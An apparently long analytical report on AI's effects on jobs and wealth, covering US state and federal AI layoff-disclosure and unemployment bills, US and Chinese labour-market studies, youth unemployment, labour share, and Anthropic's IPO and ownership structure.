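California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 in September 2026, along with three other bills on AI at work. Eloise Gómez Reyes, a Democratic state senator, introduced the bill. From July 2027, employers must tell workers if AI is responsible for a mass layoff, relocation or termination covered by the state's WARN law. The state's employment department must publish a quarterly summary of job losses caused by technology and study AI's effects on hiring and the workplace.

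Connecticut's Public Act 26-15, which took effect in October 2026, requires employers to state in their WARN notices whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological change. It also requires them to tell job applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions, which could help people who never receive a layoff notice.

As Giella describes them, neither law gives displaced workers severance or another job. A worker who knows that AI caused a layoff might choose different training, but the main benefit is better information for the public. Both laws depend on employers to identify the cause of a layoff, so they could produce the same result as New York's checkbox.

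New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, by 38 votes to 22 in the Senate and 105 to 35 in the Assembly, according to the Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The act would apply to publicly traded corporations and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would have to report how many people AI had displaced, how it had changed working hours, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. The labour department would publish the results by industry, region and size of business, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

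These reports would cover the hiring freezes and small layoffs that WARN notices miss. Employers that failed to report could be fined $500 a day, which is significant for a small business but trivial for a large one.

The Act's definitions are still loose. Employers would have to estimate job changes "due in full or in part" to AI, as Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* notes. If AI made a team of ten slightly faster and the company cut two jobs after losing a contract, one employer might report two displaced workers and another none. A total based on such reports would be hard to interpret.

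Hochul had not signed the Act by 27 August 2026. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) warned that bills passed during the session could remain undecided until the end of December. Giella's 3 December review of state laws mentions New York's checkbox but not the Act, which suggests the Act was still not law.

Hochul may veto a bill even if it has strong support in the legislature. *Full list* (Clark, 2026) reports that she signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in November. One of the vetoed bills, which had passed almost unanimously, would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026) reports that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and others had lobbied against it. Hochul objected that the warnings might violate free-speech protections, a concern that applies less clearly to reports about jobs.

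### The bills in Congress

The main federal proposals would collect data, extend unemployment benefits or tax AI companies to pay for help.

| Purpose | Bill | Sponsors | Introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Mark Warner (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican) | 2025 |
| Data | AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Jim Banks (Republican) and John Hickenlooper (Democrat), with three others | December 2025 |
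| Benefits | Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Ron Wyden, with Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren (all Democrats) | 23 October 2026 |
| Taxes and a fund | Make AI Work for Americans Act | Mark Kelly (Democrat), with no co-sponsors at introduction | 24 September 2026 |

All four bills would have to be reintroduced in the new Congress if they did not pass by early January 2027. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, according to 每日经济新闻's *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026). Their victory improves the prospects of Wyden's and Kelly's ideas, but President Trump could still veto them, and only the data bills have sponsors from both parties.

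Under the Warner-Hawley bill, companies and federal agencies would have to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would compile them in a public report. Two Democrats and a Republican introduced a House version in June 2026. The Banks-Hickenlooper bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, track how workers move between jobs and require employers to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. It would also create the AI Workforce Research Hub that the administration proposed in its AI Action Plan.

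New York's experience is a good reason to doubt that another reporting requirement would work without clearer terms. At a Senate hearing in July, Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, supported the Banks bill but asked for standard definitions, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, wanted the government to link companies' survey answers to their hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare companies that use AI with those that don't, without asking employers what caused each layoff.

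Hawley has said that experts project AI will push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years. The experts at the hearing largely played down the risk of mass unemployment and expected AI to change tasks and careers more than it eliminated jobs. This disagreement is a reason to collect data now, since Congress might otherwise spend heavily on the wrong problem. But data alone would not help workers who have already lost their jobs.

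Wyden's bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary widely between states. Benefits could last 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26. A "jobseeker's allowance" would help gig workers and others outside the regular system. People displaced by technological change could receive up to 26 more weeks of "transition wages" while they retrained (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

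Unemployment is far below the 8.5% threshold. It was 4% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). In a labour force of about 170 million, more than seven million more people would have to become unemployed to reach the threshold. AI could ruin the prospects of translators or programmers long before unemployment rose that high.

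Transition wages would suit those workers better, but someone would have to decide whether technology had caused each job loss. If employers refuse to cite AI, workers may struggle to prove that they qualify. The United States had a similar programme for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. The Labor Department had to certify each group of workers before they could receive benefits, and the programme stopped accepting new groups in 2022.

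Critics often object that longer benefits raise costs and can lead some people to delay taking a new job. This objection is weaker in a deep recession, when few jobs are available, and during retraining, when the benefits are meant to give people time. Michael Ryan, a finance expert whom Blake quotes, worries that a few months of payments will not replace a career built over 20 years.

Kelly's bill would create an AI Horizon Fund with an initial $30 billion from the federal budget, which the fund would repay over time. Taxes on digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies would provide its income. The money would support job training, small businesses and paid routes into work that relies on human judgment or physical presence. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous wages for 26 weeks, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes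 would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026).

A worker on Zhou's salary would receive $630 a week, or $16,380 over 26 weeks. That is $5,460 more than in the earlier example. If the fund spent its first $30 billion on nothing else, it could pay that increase to about 5.5 million people. Any longer-term estimate depends on how much the taxes raise, and Kelly's office did not immediately give a revenue estimate when Roll Call asked.

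The Teamsters, the American Federation of Teachers and Erika McEntarfer, a former head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, support the bill, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026). Unlike the other bills, it combines a new source of money with larger payments to workers.

The tax on AI use is the least convincing part. Leahey (2026), a tax columnist, points out that the bill taxes "computational processing" but defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. A file's size is a poor guide to how much computing produced it or whose work it replaced. A five-megabyte video made for fun would count as about 500 units, while a two-kilobyte legal memo that saved a lawyer a day of work would count as less than one.

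Other Democrats have proposed different taxes. Representative Greg Casar announced a proposal to tax tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, to fund public employment. Wyden wants an excise tax on data centres and an end to some of their tax breaks, and Warren would base a tax partly on data centres' energy use, according to Fortune (2026). Bernie Sanders would instead require AI companies to give shares to the public.

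All the taxes on use fall as heavily on helpful AI as on AI that replaces workers. A hospital that used a model to find tumours would pay as much per token as a call centre that used one to replace its staff. A tax on profits avoids this problem, but it raises nothing from a developer that is still losing money. ITEP, a tax policy research group, argues that Congress should at least strengthen the existing taxes on corporate and personal income, for example by ensuring that wealthy shareholders pay rates on investments at least as high as those other people pay on wages. Such taxes could reach gains from AI wherever they appeared, including at companies that only use it, without anyone having to define a unit of computing.

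## Entry-level jobs and wages: what payroll and vacancy data show

Counts of AI layoffs depend on employers admitting that AI was the cause, and they leave out people who were never hired. Researchers avoid both problems by using payroll records and job advertisements to compare occupations in which AI could do much of the work with those in which it could do little.

Hiring and pay among young workers in the first group help show whether AI's gains reach labour. Hiring or pay would rise if AI made these workers more productive and they shared in the benefit, and would fall if employers used AI to do the work instead.

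### How researchers measure exposure

Most American studies start from O\*NET, the Labor Department's database of the tasks in each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues (2024) produced widely used ratings of whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering quality. In the most common version of the score, a task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three of the first kind and four of the second, has an exposure score of (3 + 0.5 × 4) / 10 = 0.5. Researchers then rank occupations by score and divide them into fifths.

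A second approach is to examine what people use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts requests to Claude by occupation and separates requests that hand over a task ("automative") from requests for help with one ("augmentative"). A third approach is to identify companies that have adopted AI. Caixin Global's *The AI Job Shock Is Coming* (2026) describes a 2025 Harvard paper of this kind, which found that adopters reduced entry-level hiring but largely spared senior staff.

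Exposure scores measure what AI could do, which may be very different from what employers use it for. Exposed jobs also tend to pay well, require a degree and allow remote work, so anything else that hurts young office workers can look like an effect of AI. Studies of companies that have adopted AI come closer to measuring actual use, but early adopters may have had different hiring plans anyway.

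### The American payroll study

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study whose latest version runs to June 2026. It uses data from ADP, which handles payrolls for other employers. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month.

The researchers compared workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations with workers of the same age in the other three fifths. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment fell about 11% in the first group and grew about 10% in the second. The researchers put the gap at 19%, because for every 100 jobs the exposed group had at the start, it ended with 89 instead of the 110 it would have had if it had kept pace. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

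Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline, so the 19% figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, not because they dismissed them more often. The rate at which young workers left these jobs fell after 2022, at least as much as in the least exposed occupations.

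Experienced workers did much better. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%, compared with about 6% for the whole sample. One possible reason is that language models are better at the written, teachable knowledge that graduates bring than at what people learn from years of practice.

How people use AI also seems to matter. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude. For each standard deviation increase in this tendency, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Occupations where people mainly use Claude for help had no similar decline, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew slightly faster there.

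### What happened to American pay

Base pay changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in pay trends between more and less exposed jobs, at any age. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Starting pay for young recruits had no clear relationship with exposure.

The pay data leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and company shares, which are largest in many of the most exposed jobs. Employers rarely cut wages quickly, so a change in demand may affect hiring first. Still, there is no sign that base pay rose enough for the young people who did get exposed jobs to make up for the jobs others did not get.

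*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with slower wage growth in exposed occupations and no significant link to employment. It compares 22 broad groups of occupations in 2019 and 2023. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, and it includes the pandemic, when low-paid workers in restaurants and warehouses got unusually large raises. A test meant to isolate the change in wage growth after ChatGPT found no statistically significant effect. The payroll study is better evidence on this point because it is more recent and separates young workers from older ones.

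### Interest rates, over-hiring, tax and education

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology companies were also cutting back after hiring heavily in the pandemic. Either could have reduced entry-level hiring even if AI had no effect.

To test such explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then adjusted for other occupational features. The table gives the results for ages 22 to 25, in percentage points. The first column uses firms that ADP could follow from 2018, which lets the researchers check earlier trends.

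| Adjustment | Firms followed since 2018 | Firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates explain very little of the gap. Construction is among the occupations most sensitive to rates, but it has low exposure to AI. The gap has also kept widening long after rates peaked.

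Over-hiring during the pandemic explains more of the decline. Employment of young people in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise. That reversal was complete by November 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years. Excluding computer occupations barely changes the result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

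A tax change is another possible explanation. From 2022, American companies could no longer immediately deduct the full cost of research, including software development, which made programmers more expensive to employ. This should have affected technology companies most, so the results that exclude those companies count against this explanation. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, but the gap still grew over the following year.

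Education is the hardest explanation to rule out. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees halves the estimate in the longer sample. In the shorter one, it removes more than two-thirds, and what remains could be due to chance. After all three adjustments, what remains could be due to chance in both samples. Young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may hurt graduates because it can reproduce much of what they learned at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. The researchers therefore treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as a range, and they do not claim to have measured what AI caused.

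### American studies that find little or no effect

In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?*, New York Fed economists Audoly, Guerin and Topa (2026) studied online job advertisements collected by the data company Lightcast. They found that advertisements for AI-exposed occupations declined relative to others, but that the decline began before 2022, did not speed up after ChatGPT's release and levelled off after 2023. If AI were steadily replacing these workers, the gap should have kept growing. Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection about timing in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*.

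Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) reached a different result using 285 million job advertisements from the same company, dated from early 2018 to mid-2025. They compared occupations with similar overall exposure to AI that differed in how far AI could replace the worker. Advertisements for the more replaceable occupations fell by an average of 12%, and by 18% in the third year. A general exposure score combines jobs that AI replaces with jobs that it helps, so gains in one group can hide losses in the other. This may explain much of the disagreement, and it fits the payroll study's finding on automation.

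Most studies of whole economies find no clear link between AI and total employment, including the Danish and American studies cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A small group of workers could still be seriously harmed. Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, point out that workers under 30 make up about a quarter of American employment. A fall of about 8% in their employment would reduce the total by only 2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

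Dominski and Lee also found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. However, official surveys assign unemployed people to the last occupation they worked in, so they do not count a graduate who never gets a first job as a programmer as an unemployed programmer.

Government survey data show a much smaller gap than the payroll study does, which is a more serious problem for the study. From 2022 to 2024, the difference between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, and the survey figure could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps, both above 20 points, in professional, information and financial services. The results differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing better than others.

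Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey account for part of this difference. Some young people may also have found office jobs with employers outside the ADP sample, which contains few very small firms. AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in American white-collar industries, but 19% is likely too high for the country as a whole.

### What Chinese job advertisements show

Researchers studying China rely mainly on job advertisements. *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, covers 752.6 million advertisements posted on five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. The researchers used language models to extract 44,479 different tasks from the text and score each from 0 to 1 for how much of it a model could do. An occupation's exposure is the average score of its tasks. Java developers score about 0.64, accountants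 0.49 and food-delivery riders 0.15. The scores largely agree with American ones.

The study compares job advertisements on the two largest platforms in late 2023 with those from January to April 2026. On average, an occupation whose exposure was 0.1 higher lost about 12% more of its share of advertisements, though individual occupations varied widely. Tasks declined more slowly than occupations because many tasks also appear in jobs that are not shrinking. For instance, a company might stop advertising for a copywriter and expect its sales staff to write the copy.

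These figures are shares, so they do not prove that the number of accounting jobs fell. More advertisements for delivery riders would reduce accountants' share even if accounting firms hired as before. The researchers used shares because the platforms' coverage grew over time, which makes raw totals misleading. They also caution that a weak economy could produce the same pattern. China's property slump, for example, has reduced demand for sales staff.

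According to Yicai's *China's Labor Market in AI Era* (2026), a ShanghaiTech University report based on the same database found that AI exposure reduced demand most for jobs paying 5,000 to 8,000 yuan a month and for those requiring one to three years of experience. It had almost no effect on demand for jobs requiring five to ten years. Demand grew for exposed jobs paying more than 12,000 yuan a month. This resembles the American pattern of gains for experienced workers and losses for entry-level workers.

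The report also estimates how many job advertisements AI removed, using on-site jobs with low exposure to AI as the comparison. It puts the shortfall in exposed occupations at 2.6% in 2024, 30.1% in 2025 and 16.9% in early 2026, or about 13.6 million advertisements in total. The report suggests that companies cut too deeply in 2025 and then resumed some hiring.

That estimate is much less reliable than the finding about experience. Employment in on-site work such as nursing and freight driving grows or shrinks for reasons specific to those jobs, so it is a poor guide to how many copywriters companies would have hired without AI. The shortfall also nearly halved between 2025 and 2026, while AI models were improving quickly. The overshoot described in the paper could explain this, but so could the ordinary business cycle.

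Other Chinese evidence supports this. An executive at the recruitment platform Zhaopin said that openings for editors and customer-service staff had fallen since ChatGPT's release, while AI-related hiring had surged (Caixin Global, *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows*, 2026). Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said in an interview that employers preferred to freeze recruitment rather than dismiss staff, and that many people who did lose jobs soon found others (Caixin Global, *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). If Zhang is right, the Hangzhou ruling protects workers from dismissal, which is less common than hiring freezes.

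### Wages and the labour share in Chinese companies

Some Chinese workers earn more where demand for AI skills is strong. Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, matched 1.6 million AI-related job advertisements to a national household survey covering 2016 to 2022. Each additional 1,000 advertisements in a city was associated with wages about 0.2% to 0.3% higher. Women's wages were 0.5% to 0.7% higher, mainly in lower-skill service jobs, while men had no measurable gain. The link appeared only in the main AI clusters, such as those around Beijing and Shanghai.

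The study adjusts for permanent differences between cities and for regional trends, but a city that attracts AI companies may be booming for other reasons. Its measure also counts companies hiring people to build or use AI, which is different from companies using AI to avoid hiring. The wage data end in 2022, before Chinese companies could offer generative AI services to the public.

Research on the labour share inside companies has the same time limit. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Technology Influence Labor Share* (2025), a study of Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2022, found that AI significantly increased the share of a company's income that went to its workers. The proposed reason is that these companies shifted towards more skilled staff. If so, the share could rise because a company replaced clerks with better-paid engineers, without any benefit to the clerks.

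### Youth unemployment in China

Official figures show that urban unemployment in China is much higher among young people than older ones. In October 2026 the rate was 17.2% for ages 16 to 24, 7.3% for ages 25 to 29 and 3.9% for ages 30 to 59 (Eastmoney's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026)). The overall rate was 5.1%, and its average for the first ten months was unchanged from a year earlier (Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026)).

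China’s youth unemployment rate rises every summer when graduates enter the labour market. It was 18.9% in August 2026 and fell to 18% in September. *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) called the August figure a record, but Now Finance’s *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026) described it only as a one-year high.

Any record in China's youth unemployment rate applies only to the current series, which is less than three years old. Under the old definition, which included students, the rate reached 21.3% in June 2023. The National Bureau of Statistics then stopped publishing it and introduced a new series in January 2024, starting at 14.9% for December 2023. EconoTimes' *China's Youth Joblessness Stands at 18% as Some in Dali Seek Work* (2026) describes the current rate as covering people aged 16 to 24 in the urban labour force who are not studying.

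There is a reasonable case for excluding students, since a graduate who cannot start a career is in a different position from a student who cannot find a weekend job. But the change also replaced an embarrassingly high figure with a lower one, and the old and new figures cannot be compared. Neither version counts young people who have stopped looking for work.

The figures cannot show how much of the problem comes from AI, because they do not separate occupations exposed to AI from others. Youth unemployment was already very high in June 2023, before China had approved its first public chatbots. Universities have also expanded faster than the economy has created graduate jobs. Peking University BiMBA describes research that found about 40% to 45% of job applications did not match the applicant's level or field of study.

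### Why the national labour share does not settle the question

The labour share should eventually show whether workers as a whole are gaining from AI. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for non-farm businesses was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. It fell after 2000 and reached 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest level since the series began in 1947.

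In China, labor's share of national output fell from the mid-1990s until around 2010, then partly recovered, to roughly half. Part of the fall came from a 2004 change in how statisticians classified the income of self-employed people. China has no comparable quarterly series, and its detailed national accounts appear about two years late, so they contain little information about the recent spread of AI.

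Most of the American decline happened before generative AI existed. Economists have attributed it to import competition, weaker unions, the growth of very profitable companies and cheaper machinery, but they still disagree about how much each contributed. Any effect of AI would add to this existing trend.

The effect found in the payroll study is also too small to change the national labour share much. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A 19% shortfall in that group is at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19, or about 1.1% of all jobs. Even if the workers missing from those jobs would have earned average pay, none of them found other work and output stayed the same, a labour share of 54% would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points.

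Workers can earn more even when labour's share of income falls. Suppose AI raises a country's income from 100 to 110, and total pay rises from 60 to 63. Workers earn 5% more, but their share falls from 60% to about 57% because owners of capital receive 7 of the extra 10.

### How to test whether regulation protects jobs

None of these studies measures the effect of a regulation on employment or pay. Comparing China with the United States would not isolate that effect, because the countries also differ in growth, property markets, universities and much else. A useful test needs data on similar employers, only some of which are covered by a new rule, from before and after the rule takes effect.

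Chinese researchers have used this design to study policies that promote AI. Zeng and Zhao's *The impact of AI development on labor income share of enterprises* uses the creation of national AI pilot zones to study listed companies from 2016 to 2022. Researchers could use the same design to study a rule that protects workers.

The Hangzhou court published its ruling on 28 April 2026, and the database that Chen and colleagues built has monthly advertisements by city. A researcher could compare exposed with less exposed occupations in Hangzhou, before and after the ruling, and then make the same comparison in similar cities such as Suzhou and Nanjing. For example, suppose advertisements changed as follows:

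| | Exposed occupations | Less exposed occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou | −12% | −3% | −9 points |
| Similar cities | −10% | −4% | −6 points |

The estimated effect of the ruling would be −9 − (−6) = −3 points. Employers in Hangzhou would have become slightly more reluctant to advertise exposed jobs, perhaps because they feared they would be unable to dismiss people later. To check whether the result was due to chance, the researcher could repeat the calculation for other cities and earlier dates, where the ruling should have had no effect.

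The test may understate the ruling's effect, because the ruling applied national law and received national publicity, so employers in Suzhou may have reacted too. The October guidelines then covered the whole country, leaving less than six months for a clean comparison. Job advertisements also cannot show whether employers dismissed fewer people, which was the point of the ruling. To measure dismissals, researchers would need social insurance records, which show when a worker joins or leaves a company.

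California's SB 951, the law on disclosing AI's role in mass layoffs, offers a better opportunity because it has a clear starting date, July 2027, and generally covers only sites with at least 75 workers. Researchers could compare sites just above and just below that threshold to see whether layoffs and entry-level hiring in jobs exposed to AI diverge after the law takes effect. They would also need data from before July 2027, because the larger sites already have to give notice of mass layoffs. Similar employers in states without such a law would provide a second check.

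Employers might respond by bringing layoffs forward to early 2027 or by dismissing 49 people at a time, because the law applies only from 50. A study should therefore start with data from before the bill's signing in September 2026 and look for an unusual number of layoffs involving just under 50 people. Because the law requires only disclosure, it may well have no effect on jobs. Researchers would have to measure hiring separately to learn whether young workers benefit.

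## Anthropic's stock market listing and the ownership of American AI

People can also gain from AI by owning the companies that profit from it. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its filings list its largest owners and their rights, and can be used to trace who has gained so far.

### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic and a few existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The sale was the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record, and far larger than the Hong Kong listings of Chinese developers earlier in the year. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

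Existing holders sold only 23.6 million of the shares, worth about $2 billion. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that nearly all the money went to the company, which expects to keep about $117 billion after fees and expenses. Anthropic has to pay about $70.7 billion under existing contracts in the 12 months after September 2026, mostly for computing. Five of the seven private buyers already supply it with chips or computing capacity, so some of their investment is likely to return to them as revenue.

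Reports of Anthropic's value differ because they count different shares. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (Inquisitr, 2026) gives about $1.5 trillion at the offer price. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, even though it uses a higher share price of $97. The larger valuation includes shares that Anthropic may issue later, for example to employees or to lenders who convert their loans. At $83, the roughly 13.3 billion shares already issued were worth about $1.1 trillion.

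### Who owns the company

The table gives the largest holdings Anthropic has disclosed, valued at the offer price. The figures for Amazon and Google come from *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The figures for the founders and Anthropic's own charitable fund come from *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

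| Holder | Shares | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | $161 billion |
| Google | 1.77 billion | $147 billion |
| Seven co-founders | About 240 million each | About $20 billion each, $139 billion together |
| Buyers in the public offering | 1.127 billion | $93.5 billion |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 846.8 million | About $70 billion |

Amazon and Google have invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic between them and had a paper gain of about $260 billion at the offer price. Amazon could gain more because it also holds notes convertible into shares. Full conversion would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%.

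Employees, investment funds and other companies own most of the rest. Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led a $65 billion funding round in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, according to MoneyWeek's *Anthropic kicks off its IPO process*. Six months later the comparable valuation was about $1.5 trillion, including $118 billion of new money from the IPO and the private sale.

### Who controls it

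Most of Anthropic's owners have little say in how it is run. Amazon, Google and the other private buyers hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never exceed 49.9% of the vote. The remaining 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. That share has no claim on profits, so the founders can sell or give away nearly all their other stock and still control the general vote.

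The founders' vote, however, decides only three of the seven seats on Anthropic's board. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four directors. Existing trustees choose new ones. The current trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the registration filing, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees receive another class of shares, which carries votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz also considers the trust better suited to corporate governance than to AI safety. Neither the trust nor the founders are accountable to the workers whose jobs Claude may change.

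### A value based on future profit

Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit in the second quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mainly because the rising share price increased the accounting cost of its convertible notes. Mowshowitz still calls the company profitable because it generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year. It is defensible to call Anthropic either loss-making or profitable, but neither its earnings nor its cash flow comes close to explaining a price above $1 trillion.

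At the third quarter's rate, Anthropic would take in $68 billion a year. A $1.5 trillion valuation is about 22 times that. Investors are paying for profits they expect Anthropic to make later, and Mowshowitz finds no sign in the filing that the company plans to pay dividends. For now, shareholders can cash in their gains only by selling their shares.

The gain can also shrink quickly. At the first day's closing price, people who had bought at the $83 offer price had gained about $15.8 billion. The shares closed at $88.91 the next day, erasing more than half of that gain, and fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

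### How $100 billion of share value would be divided

Suppose American AI companies become $100 billion more valuable, and American households own them in the same proportions as they own shares in general. The Federal Reserve's estimates show how much each group of households would gain.

The Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* shows that in the first quarter of 2026, the poorest half of households held 1.1% of corporate shares and mutual funds, and the next 40% held 11.6%. The richest tenth held the remaining 87.3%.

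The figures for groups within the richest tenth are slightly older. In the third quarter of 2025, the top 1% held $28.3 trillion, including $13.3 trillion held by the top 0.1%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* and a companion series. Another companion series shows that the 90th to 99th percentiles held $20.9 trillion, which brings the richest tenth's holdings to $49.2 trillion. If this was 87.3% of the total, the total was about $56.4 trillion, and the top 1% held about 50% of it.

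The last column below divides each group's gain by its number of households, assuming 134 million in the whole country.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks and funds | Gain from $100 billion | Average gain per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 23.6% | $23.6 billion | $176,000 |
| Rest of the top 1% | 26.6% | $26.6 billion | $22,000 |
| Next 9% | 37.1% | $37.1 billion | $3,100 |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $11.6 billion | $220 |
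| Poorest half | 1.1% | $1.1 billion | $16 |

These figures are estimates, because the Fed surveys households every three years and projects the figures for the quarters since the last survey, according to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*. The Fed's category also includes shares in private corporations, according to its *Distributional Financial Accounts*, and owners of family firms are often rich. Foreigners also own a sizeable part of the American stock market, so less than the full $100 billion would reach American households.

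The pattern predates AI, but AI has recently raised the sums involved. American households' stock holdings, including those in retirement accounts, rose by $10.71 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly gain in the chart accompanying *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). Peck and Phillips call stock investors the one group that benefits wholly from AI. That is a fair description of the market, though many investors also have jobs that AI could threaten.

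### Why a new listing is more concentrated

Ordinary savers can rarely buy a company's shares before it lists, so founders, employees, venture capital funds and corporate partners collect the gains from its early growth. Anthropic was already worth nearly $1 trillion in May, and the IPO sold only about 8% of its issued shares to the public.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 12.6% of its issued shares, so a $100 billion rise in the company's value would bring them about $12.6 billion before any donations. In the example above, where a rise of the same size is spread across the market, the poorest 90% of American households, roughly 120 million, would receive $12.7 billion between them.

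Amazon's and Google's stakes offset this a little. The two companies own 28% of Anthropic, and millions of people own shares in them through retirement accounts and index funds. That part of the gain would be divided roughly as in the table. The other large holders include venture capital funds, whose investors are often university endowments, pension funds and wealthy families, so some of their gain also reaches people with no direct stake in Anthropic.

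### Pensions, index funds and taxes

Only 19% of American families owned individual stocks directly in 2025 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Many more own stocks through retirement plans, which the worked example leaves out because the Federal Reserve counts them separately. The top 0.1% hold 1.2% of the money in defined-contribution plans, in which workers build up their own accounts (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*), and the rest of the top 1% hold 10.6% (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*).

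If a quarter of the $100 billion gain went to such accounts, and the rest followed the table, the top 1% would receive about $41 billion instead of $50 billion. Retirement plans therefore make a difference, but they mainly help people who have had steady, well-paid jobs, and a graduate who cannot find a first job has no account.

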